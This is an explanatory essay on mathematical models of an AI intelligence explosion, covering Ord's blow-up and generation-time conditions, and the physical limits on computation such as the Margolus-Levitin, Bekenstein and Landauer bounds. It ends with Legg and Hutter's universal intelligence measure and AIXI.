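Solomonoff's 1985 model applied similar arithmetic to AI. It followed the growth of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, as spending on AI rose and computing became cheaper. Its central argument needs very little mathematics. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems take over all the research that keeps this going. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast and so halves the time to the next, which gives the same series as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay:

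2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed is infinite.

Each doubling takes the AI researchers the same amount of thinking, two years' worth at their original speed. After 20 doublings, they run about a million times faster than at the start, and the curve is two minutes from infinity. They can do the thinking for the next doubling in one minute, but in that minute someone must also build the new chips, install them and move the researchers onto them. After 30 doublings, all of this must happen in about a seventeenth of a second. The argument assumes that everything in the loop, including the factories, speeds up along with the thinking.

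Moravec asked how quickly machines must speed up for the argument to work. Suppose each generation of machines takes the same amount of thinking to design, and the first takes two years. If the second generation runs twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the design times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and onwards. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the model never reaches infinity in a finite time. The first twenty years alone contain more than 12,000 generations. If the speeds instead rise as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the times add up to about 3.3 years, at which point the model reaches infinity. The speeds therefore don't have to double each time, but increasing by the same amount each time isn't enough. Moravec thought the assumptions that lead to infinity were too optimistic, according to Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological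 Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*.

Kendiukhov's own model shows how such a forecast can produce a date. At first human engineers improve AI, and because their intelligence stays the same, AI grows exponentially. Once AI matches them, it does the engineering itself, and the equation changes to *r* = 2. Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance, which doubled every 18 months, and assumed that people were 100 times ahead of it. AI then takes ten years to catch up and about two more to reach infinity. A starting gap ten times larger would add only five years.

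This insensitivity to the gap makes the forecast look more reliable than it is, because the model is far more sensitive to *r*. If AI took over at the same speed but with *r* = 1.1, the last stage would take about 22 years instead of two, and with *r* = 1 it would never end. Data from before the takeover can't show which value of *r* is right, because all of these versions are the same until then. Kendiukhov acknowledged that current trends alone cannot determine the later equation, and called the calculation an illustration.

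Kendiukhov also didn't think an AI could actually have an infinite level of development. The paper calls the infinite version a "strong" singularity and the mere passing of human intelligence a "weak" one. The strong definition is still convenient because people disagree about what level of AI would count as a singularity, and a curve that goes to infinity passes every level on the way, so the modeller doesn't have to choose one. But the calculation then gives a date for an event that the modeller doesn't expect. The dates when the curve passes particular finite levels are more useful, provided that the equation still holds there.

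Several recent models of recursive self-improvement get their value of *r* from the economics of research. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, they start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA*/*dt* = *δL^λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *β* is positive because new ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

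AI changes this because it can do the research. In these models *A* is how efficiently AI uses computing power, and the research workforce is computing power multiplied by *A*. Now *A* enters the equation twice, and with computing power held constant its total exponent is *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* were 0.8 and *β* were 0.5, *r* would be 1.3 and the curve would reach infinity. So a theory in which ideas get harder to find can still have a singularity, as long as the extra research labour more than makes up for the difficulty. Even then, it is the supply of AI labour that becomes infinite, and Ord prefers to call this a labour explosion.

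### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with *Aʳ*, everything that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. It would be easy to conclude that faster-than-exponential growth always does, but Ord showed that this is an accident of the formula. He replaced *kAʳ* with a general function *f*(*A*), the speed of improvement at level *A*, and asked how long the whole climb takes. A small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*), so the time from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

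*t** = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

Ord's *blow-up condition* is that this integral is finite. If it is, and *f*(*A*) stays above zero as *A* rises, the curve reaches infinity at time *t**. In the worked example with *r* = 2, the integral is exactly ten years. With *r* = 1 and the same *k*, each tenfold rise takes another 23 years, however high the curve already is, so the integral is infinite.

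Between these cases lies *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, Kurzweil's doubly exponential equation, in which the logarithm of *A* itself grows exponentially. Suppose that the speed of improvement is 0.1 × *A* log *A* a year, with natural logarithms, and that *A* starts at the number *e*, about 2.718. It reaches 15 after ten years, about 1,600 after twenty, 530 million after thirty and 5 × 10²³ after forty. The growth rate never stops rising, and yet *A* is finite on every date. (If *A* started at exactly 1, its logarithm would be zero and it would never grow at all, which is why the speed has to stay above zero.)

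| Speed of improvement | How *A* grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Exponentially | No |
| *A* log *A* | Doubly exponentially | No |
| *A* (log *A*)² | In the end, faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| *A*² | Hyperbolically | Yes |
| *e^A* | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | Yes |

The table shows that a small change in the growth formula can determine whether the curve reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm in *A* log *A*, or even raising it to the power of 1.01, makes the curve reach infinity. Multiplying *A* log *A* by the much slower-growing factor log(log *A*) does not. The curve in the last row lags behind the hyperbolas for almost its whole length but still reaches infinity.

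Ord gives one way that real research might follow *A* log *A*. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes a little more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size, then their combined output is proportional to *A* log *A*. Ord admits that this holds only under narrow conditions, and that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily change the growth rate. He writes that this kind of growth would be little more than a footnote if continuous equations were all that mattered.

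Measurements alone can't establish whether the blow-up condition holds, because it depends on *f*(*A*) at every level up to infinity, and nobody can observe all of those levels. If *A* starts at 1 and grows with *k* = 0.1 and *r* = 1.01, it reaches 169 after fifty years, compared with 148 for a plain exponential. Measures of AI capability are rough enough to hide a gap of that size, but the first curve goes to infinity in year 1,000 and the second never does. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out such a singularity from growth over a limited range. Evidence of rising returns still makes further acceleration more likely.

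### How long does one round take?

All of these equations are continuous, as if an AI system improved itself at every instant and immediately used each improvement to make the next. Real research happens in rounds, because someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with its successor. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises once in each such interval. A smooth curve describes steps that short well, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

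Suppose *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If the rule is instead applied once a year, adding *A*² to *A* each time, the values at the end of each year are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is doubly exponential, but each round adds a finite amount to a finite number. As long as the rounds stay the same length, no rule of this kind can produce an infinity. Ord shows that even adding *e^A* each time, which soon gives towers of exponentials, isn't enough.

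Infinity becomes possible again only if the rounds get shorter. Ord borrows the term *generation time* from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and uses it for the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. His main theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
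- Capability grows without bound as the rounds go on.

If only finitely many rounds fit in before a given date, capability is still finite on that date, because each round adds a finite amount. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds won't take it past that bound. But if infinitely many rounds fit in before the date and capability has no upper bound, it passes every finite level by then.

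Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In Ord's first example, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, and each one multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Growth is extremely fast, but these times have no finite sum (the same series is why Moravec's steady speed-up fails), so *A* never becomes infinite. In Ord's second example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. These times add up to about 100.6 years, at which point *A* is infinite. Yet *A* takes more than sixty years and about 10⁴³ rounds just to reach 100.

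So the curve reaches infinity because the rounds get shorter, and how much each one achieves hardly matters. An average doubling time that falls towards zero doesn't mean that infinity is near, because this can also happen when the rounds have a fixed length and their gains grow fast enough. Ord gives the example of capability growing by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on. This would multiply capability about 310 times over a year, but the pattern could continue for ever without reaching infinity.

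The theorem also explains what was wrong with von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population. For people, the generation time is the average age of parents when their children are born. For the population to become infinite by a fixed date, that age would have to fall towards zero, even if food and space were unlimited and people wanted as many children as possible.

Solomonoff's and Moravec's models pass this test because they include explicit generation times that shrink fast enough. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could do the same. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and improving the main training run of a large model takes months. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work. But these loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research,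 and the improvements would soon run out if nothing else changed.

This is a judgement, and Ord has no measurements of how far the times could fall. But the argument against infinity only requires that rounds can never get shorter than some fixed minimum, even a thousandth of a second. The argument also holds if many loops run at once, or if progress is treated as continuous with a delay, because each improvement still has to wait for an earlier one to take effect.

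Growth can still be explosive when rounds have a minimum length. Suppose each round in Solomonoff's series doubles capability and the first lasts 104 weeks. Each later round takes half as long as the one before until rounds reach a minimum of one week.

| Round | Length (weeks) | Weeks since the start | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 | 2 |
| 2 | 52 | 156 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 182 | 8 |
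| 4 | 13 | 195 | 16 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 201.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 204.75 | 64 |
| 7 | 1.625 | 206.375 | 128 |
| 8 | 1 | 207.375 | 256 |
| 60 | 1 | 259.375 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

With the floor, capability at week 208 is 256 instead of infinite, and it then doubles every week, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth. The two versions are identical for the first seven rounds, so anyone watching would see the acceleration that the infinite model predicts. The difference would appear only in the eighth round, during the last two weeks before the supposed singularity.

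The minimum length of a round matters much more to a practical forecast than the infinity does. If no round could be shorter than 26 weeks, capability would be 16 after four years and about 65,000 after ten. With the one-week minimum, it would be about 2 × 10⁹⁶ after ten years. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, which would be useful given how much the forecast depends on them.

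The larger figure far exceeds the number of atoms in the visible universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. If capability means something like computing speed or the number of AI workers, growth would have to slow for some other reason long before capability reached that figure.

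## What limits do the laws of physics set on a thinking machine?

Recursive self-improvement runs on computers, which need energy, take up space and give off heat. Physicists have worked out how much computing a given amount of energy, space and time allows. These limits are finite, though far above anything engineers can build. They apply to any present or future design because they don't depend on how a machine works.

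### How fast can a kilogram compute?

A computer takes a step by moving from one state to another that is clearly distinct from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. In 1998, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change:

*t* ≥ *h*/4*E*

Here *E* is the system's average energy, measured from its lowest possible energy, and *h* is Planck's constant. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinct from the original only when the parts have drifted far enough out of step, which takes longer when the average energy is low.

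One joule of energy allows at most about 6 × 10³³ changes of state a second. A system can reach this rate by flipping back and forth between two states. If it has to pass through a long series of new states, the limit is half as high.

In 2000, the MIT researcher Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Lloyd wrote the maximum rate as 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, where *ħ* is *h*/2π, and put all of that energy to work:

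2 × (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

Extra processors wouldn't raise the total. If a thousand of them share the energy equally, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had conjectured a similar limit in 1962, that no system, living or artificial, could process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram of its mass. Physicists now usually give Bremermann's limit as *c*²/*h*, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, which is a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd noted critics' objection that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, but the later theorem doesn't rely on Bremermann's argument.

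Real laptops are much slower because nearly all of their energy stays locked in their mass and they use billions of electrons to store one bit. The ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at almost 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, tens of billions of times fewer than the ultimate laptop. That is a more realistic limit for a machine that has to stay solid.

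The theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinct state. Lloyd derived a limit on computing from it by assuming that every logical operation needs such a change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a counterexample to that assumption. In Jordan's design for a quantum computer, the clock that triggers each operation is a wave spread over a huge number of steps at once. As the wave moves along, the machine can carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinct states, so the number of operations per second for each unit of energy has no upper limit.

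Jordan still thought it unlikely that our universe permits unlimited computing speed. To run ever faster on a fixed amount of energy, his design would need ever stronger forces between its parts, and whether it could cope with noise is an open question. Computing speed is also limited if there is a minimum distance between parts and a maximum speed for signals. If the parts are one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, light needs 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between them. A 2017 review, *Quantum speed limits*, repeats Jordan's point that energy alone doesn't determine computing speed. Lloyd's figure is therefore a sensible estimate of the maximum speed, but the theorem alone doesn't prove it.

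### How much can it remember?

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981, after thinking about what happens when matter falls into a black hole. The matter takes its disorder, or *entropy*, with it. If a small, light box could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Entropy also measures how many bits a system can store, so the *Bekenstein bound* limits the information *I* in a region of radius *R* that contains energy *E*:

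*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere. Lloyd estimated the laptop's memory from the entropy of the hot radiation inside it and got only 2 × 10³¹ bits. The bound is therefore very loose for most objects.

Black holes do reach the bound, but this doesn't make them good computers. If you squeezed the laptop until it became a black hole, its radius would be about 10⁻²⁷ metres and its memory would shrink to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes. It would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, a physicist who founded an AI company considers whether some computers "will become black holes before they become gods". Any machine that kept packing more energy into the same space would eventually become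 a black hole.

Programming such a machine may also be impossible. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) pointed out in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that the number of operations a black hole performs in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, while its memory grows only with the square. Even a tiny error rate would therefore fill the memory with errors. For a one-kilogram black hole, the rate would have to stay below about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and there would be no way to repair the machine from outside.

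The Bekenstein bound is better established for some meanings of "information" than for others. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, gave it a precise form that follows from quantum theory in flat space, where gravity is negligible. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the broader reading, a limit on all the information that matter can carry, "folklore rather than established fact". They studied messages sent to a receiver with access to only part of space. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but *zero-bits*, a weaker resource useful for tasks such as checking whether two quantum states match, could exceed it by any amount.

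The violation disappeared when Hayden and Wang restricted the sender in the same way as the receiver. That case is closer to a computer's memory, because a computer both writes and reads its data in a limited space with limited energy. So the violation probably doesn't allow a machine to have unlimited memory in a limited space.

A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. With *n* bits, it has at most 2ⁿ possible states. That number is enormous for any realistic *n*, but one of the programs among them must be the best at any given task, so better software can't produce infinite improvement on finite hardware.

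### How large can one machine be?

A larger machine has more energy and more memory, but its parts take longer to communicate. Light crosses Lloyd's ten-centimetre laptop in about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. In that time each bit could flip billions of times, so most of the computing has to happen in separate places that haven't yet received one another's latest results. A signal takes 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and almost 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit. A machine that big could do a vast amount of thinking in parallel, but any thought that involved all of it would be slow by human standards. Beyond some size, it makes more sense to describe such a machine as a society than as one entity.

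The speed of light also limits how quickly a machine can gather resources. In the series that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky used, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so the machine couldn't have reached it by then. It would have at most the matter in the Solar System, about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. At Lloyd's maximum rate, this much matter could perform about 10⁸¹ operations a second, an enormous but finite number.

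The same argument works for any date. After *t* years, a machine that began on Earth can have used only matter within *t* light years of Earth, and that region contains finite energy. This is the simplest physical objection to a machine becoming infinitely powerful by a definite date, and it doesn't depend on how the universe will end.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that forgetting has a price. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into the same state. The underlying laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the lost information must go somewhere, and it ends up as random motion in the surroundings, which is heat. The minimum is

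*kT* ln 2 joules per bit

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

To compare this with a real chip, we need to know how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. The AI research organisation Forethought made the comparison in a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It put the efficiency of current AI chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, so one operation uses about 10⁻¹³ joules, 35 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns sixteen bits into eight, so it erases at least eight bits, which Forethought rounded up to ten to cover intermediate steps. The minimum for one operation is then about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and today's chips use around three million times as much.

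This gap has roughly two parts. First, the transistors waste energy. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a transistor in a modern chip dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation, some 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. Second, the chips do far more switching and moving of data than the arithmetic requires. One arithmetic operation uses as much energy as a thousand of these logical operations, although it would have to erase only about ten bits.

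Engineers are unlikely to close the whole gap with present methods. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient. The remaining improvement, a factor of more than ten thousand, would need a different technology. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". That is fair for the next few years, but it is little evidence of what AI systems might design later.

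The human brain shows that much more efficient thinking is possible, though how much more is unclear. Reilly and Lloyd compare the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts needed to train a large language model, and find that training draws about 100,000 times as much power. But a brain takes decades to train. It uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, while a three-month training run at two megawatts uses about 4,400, so the energy gap is closer to a factor of 1,000. Reilly and Lloyd also argue that the path to artificial general intelligence lies in new kinds of computing, not in scaling up current designs. Their figures don't establish that, because an inefficient machine can still be capable if it has enough electricity.

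Some theorists are trying to find the minimum energy that intelligence itself requires, not just the minimum for erasing a bit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions a 2025 paper by Perrier that derives such bounds from Landauer's principle. Any such figure will depend on what counts as the task and what counts as part of the machine.

#### Power and waste heat

Once chips reach Landauer's minimum, erasing more bits per second at a given temperature takes proportionally more power. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes this ceiling in a model of recursive self-improvement, along with limits like Bekenstein's and Bremermann's, and subtracts the electricity lost in conversion and cooling. If we ignore those losses, a one-gigawatt data centre that now performs 10²² operations a second could reach about 3 × 10²⁸ with ideal chips before it needed more power to go faster.

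The power supply for AI could grow a great deal. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000 times, for a combined factor of 300,000. Collecting all of the Sun's light in space would add another factor of about a billion. With chips near Landauer's minimum, this would allow roughly twenty orders of magnitude more computing than today, before any improvement in software.

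On Earth, heat may become a problem first. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat from human energy use would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water. Energy from fusion or fossil fuels counts toward this limit because it adds heat that the planet must radiate into space, while sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway doesn't count. By a simple estimate that ignores the greenhouse effect, the limit is around 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 20,000 times humanity's present energy use, though people would be in serious trouble long before that.

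*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will be the main bottleneck for AI within decades, ahead of data and capital. The arithmetic supports this if the growth continues. Starting from Forethought's figure for AI's electricity use, about 26 doublings would reach the Kelvin Limit, so at one doubling a year the planet would boil in the early 2050s. Nobody would let the trend run that far. More efficient chips would also allow more computing for the same heat, and the largest machines could move into space, so this limit applies to a planet and not to AI in general.

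### Can a computer avoid the cost of erasing?

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses nothing, because you can work out the input from the output. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can perform any calculation in such steps if it has some extra memory for intermediate results. It can copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear the workspace without erasing anything. This approach, called *reversible computing*, could in principle use far less energy than Landauer's minimum suggests, and Forethought accepts that it might raise the ceiling for chips.

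Every physical machine makes errors, and correcting an error means getting rid of the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd calculated that if each step goes wrong with a small probability *ε*, a calculation of *t* steps must dispose of about *tε* log(1/*ε*) bits. With one error in 10¹⁵ steps, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per step on average, so at room temperature a joule would be enough for about 7 × 10³³ steps. This would be far better than today's chips. But the total energy still grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, so an endless calculation at a fixed temperature and error rate needs endless energy.

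Error correction also limits the ultimate laptop. Lloyd calculated that it could remove errors quickly enough only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output, would have to flow through a box the size of a milk carton. He concluded that a practical machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

### How much computing does the universe allow?

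Lloyd's 2002 paper *Computational capacity of the universe* extended the calculation from a laptop to everything we could in principle have observed. He multiplied the energy inside that region by the age of the universe and applied the same speed limit. The result is about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, roughly the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the *Planck time*. The Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale below which physicists need a quantum theory of gravity. The matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

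These estimates are accurate only to within a few powers of ten, and the larger memory figure depends on an incomplete theory. For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all human-built computers had by then performed at most about 10³¹ operations in total.

Lloyd's total covers only the past. Whether the future allows an infinite number of operations was an open question for much of the twentieth century, and Dyson gave an ingenious argument that it does. In the 1979 paper that later inspired Tipler, he assumed that the universe would expand and cool forever. Because the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, thinking takes less energy as the surroundings get colder. A civilisation could think for a while, hibernate while its waste heat escaped, and wake when its surroundings were colder.

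Suppose each waking period uses half the remaining energy. The civilisation then spends ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … of its original store, which never exceeds the whole. If it also waits each time until the temperature has halved, half the energy is enough for as many thoughts as before. It can therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy. The thoughts become slower and the sleeps longer, but the thinkers wouldn't notice. As with Tipler's computer, the number of thoughts grows without limit but is finite at any given time.

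The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that the scheme fails, and Dyson replied that it could still work if the thinkers used analogue computers instead of digital ones, according to *The Beginning and the End*. But he accepted that it fails in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. Such a universe has a horizon beyond which space recedes faster than light, and the horizon gives off faint radiation. At the present expansion rate, the radiation's temperature is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Because this is above absolute zero, the energy needed for a thought stops falling.

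Krauss and Starkman calculated this limit in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They imagined a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for the round trip, and the expansion of space stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore receives 1/64 of the total, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. That is enough to erase 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the temperature of the horizon.

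If the machines compute where they are and send home only the results, the total is about a sixth as large, because each has limited time before it drifts out of contact. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* reports a similar limit that the physicist Raphael Bousso reached by different reasoning. He argued that in an accelerating universe, no single experiment can ever access more than about 10¹²² bits.

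The past and future totals are so close because both depend on the square of a cosmic timescale measured in Planck times, and the age of the universe happens to be similar to the timescale of its expansion.

Reversible computing might allow more operations from the same energy than Krauss and Starkman calculated, because they assumed that processing each bit uses as much energy as erasing it. But the radiation from the cosmological horizon is permanent, so some errors should always occur, and correcting them would eventually use up the energy supply.

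A growth curve can reach these totals quickly. Krauss and Starkman calculated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. At one doubling every 18 months, that is 400 doublings, or a factor of 10¹²⁰. In the example from the last section where no round of improvement takes less than a week, capability grows by the same factor in under twelve years. If capability means computing power, the speed of light would stop the growth much earlier.

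### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Some philosophers and mathematicians have designed machines that would finish an infinite calculation. The simplest is the *Zeno machine*, which speeds up in the same way as Solomonoff's computers. If its first step takes one second, it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. This is an example of *hypercomputation*, which is computation that no ordinary computer could perform, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. A Zeno machine could find out by running all of the program's steps, even if there were infinitely many, and checking whether it had stopped.

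This description is logically consistent, but physics stops the machine early. If the first step takes one second, then after 144 halvings each step takes less than the Planck time. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, flipping a bit that fast requires about 3 × 10⁹ joules. The working part would also have to be smaller than the Planck length, or light couldn't cross it in time. That much energy in that little space would form a black hole larger than the part, so the machine fails before step 150. Tipler's Omega Point is in effect a Zeno machine too, and it also has to get past the Planck scale.

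General relativity offers a subtler possibility, since time can pass at different rates for different observers. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can run forever while someone else waits only a finite time for the result. The usual example is an idealised rotating black hole. The computer stays outside and keeps computing forever, while the observer falls in and reaches an inner boundary after a finite time by their own watch. Signals from the entire future of the outside universe reach the observer by then, so if the computer ever finds an answer, the observer receives it before crossing the boundary.

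No step in the computer's work has to be fast, so the objection to Zeno machines doesn't apply. But the computer must run forever with endless energy and memory, which the cosmic totals rule out if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The black hole would also evaporate, in about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years if it has the mass of the Sun, by the formula that Reilly and Lloyd use. A more immediate problem is that light falling in over an infinite future would reach the observer within a finite time, with its energy multiplied without limit. It would burn up the observer and probably destroy the inner boundary as well.

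Even if all of this worked, the observer would have learnt the answer to one question. The machine would be remarkable, but not infinitely intelligent or powerful.

### What would new physics have to change?

Physicists would be much more surprised to see some of these bounds fail than others.

| Bound | What it rests on | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin | A theorem of quantum mechanics; as a cap on operations, it needs further assumptions | A failure of quantum mechanics, or designs like Jordan's with unlimited forces |
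| Speed of light | Relativity, with no known exception | Signals that travel faster than light |
| Landauer | The second law of thermodynamics; it covers erasure only | A failure of the second law, or reversible computing with no errors at all |
| Bekenstein | A proof for one precise form without gravity; the general form is a conjecture | A quantum theory of gravity with no limit on information in a region |
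| Cosmic totals | Observations of the universe's expansion | Acceleration that fades, or access to another universe |

The last row is the least certain, because it is a forecast about the whole future of the universe based on a few billion years of its past. If the vacuum energy behind the acceleration slowly faded to nothing, the horizon's temperature would fall towards zero, and Dyson's scheme might work without any change to the basic laws of computing. But it would only allow an endless series of ever slower thoughts.

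For a machine to become infinitely powerful by a fixed date, several well-tested parts of physics would have to fail together, and in a way that a machine could exploit. Faster-than-light travel alone would let it collect matter from further away, but it would still have to get rid of its waste heat. A loophole in the Bekenstein bound would allow unlimited memory, but filling that memory by a fixed date would still require unlimited speed.

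## Could anything be infinitely intelligent or all-powerful?

Even if the physical limits all turned out to be wrong and a machine could compute arbitrarily fast, it wouldn't follow that the machine was infinitely intelligent, because it isn't clear what infinite intelligence would mean.

A forecast can fail in three ways. It can contradict itself, like a prediction that one villager, the barber, will shave exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. It can lack a definite meaning, like a prediction that next summer will be infinitely pleasant. Or it can be meaningful but false, like von Foerster's prediction of an infinite population. New evidence could in principle show that a forecast that seems false is true, but it can't make a contradictory forecast true, and it has no bearing on a vague one until someone defines its terms.

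The claim that computing speed will become infinite is meaningful, but the physics in the last section suggests that it is false. It is harder to tell whether "infinite intelligence", "knows everything" and "can do anything" are meaningful.

### Scoring every possible agent

To call something infinitely intelligent, you need a scale on which intelligence can be infinite, and the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence doesn't provide one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter presented that definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of it mathematically.

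An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a reward if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

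Legg and Hutter tested their agents, on paper, in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they had to count some more than others, and they chose to favour simple ones. The complexity *K*(*μ*) of an environment *μ* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves its weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about a millionth. The score of an agent *π* is then

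*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the sum runs over all of them. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward from any one environment at 1. The weights add up to at most 1 as well, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can only play chess, and chess is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards scores higher, and programs that plan ahead score higher still. For example, in an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, so it never gets the larger reward.

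The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, works out what could follow from each possible action, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

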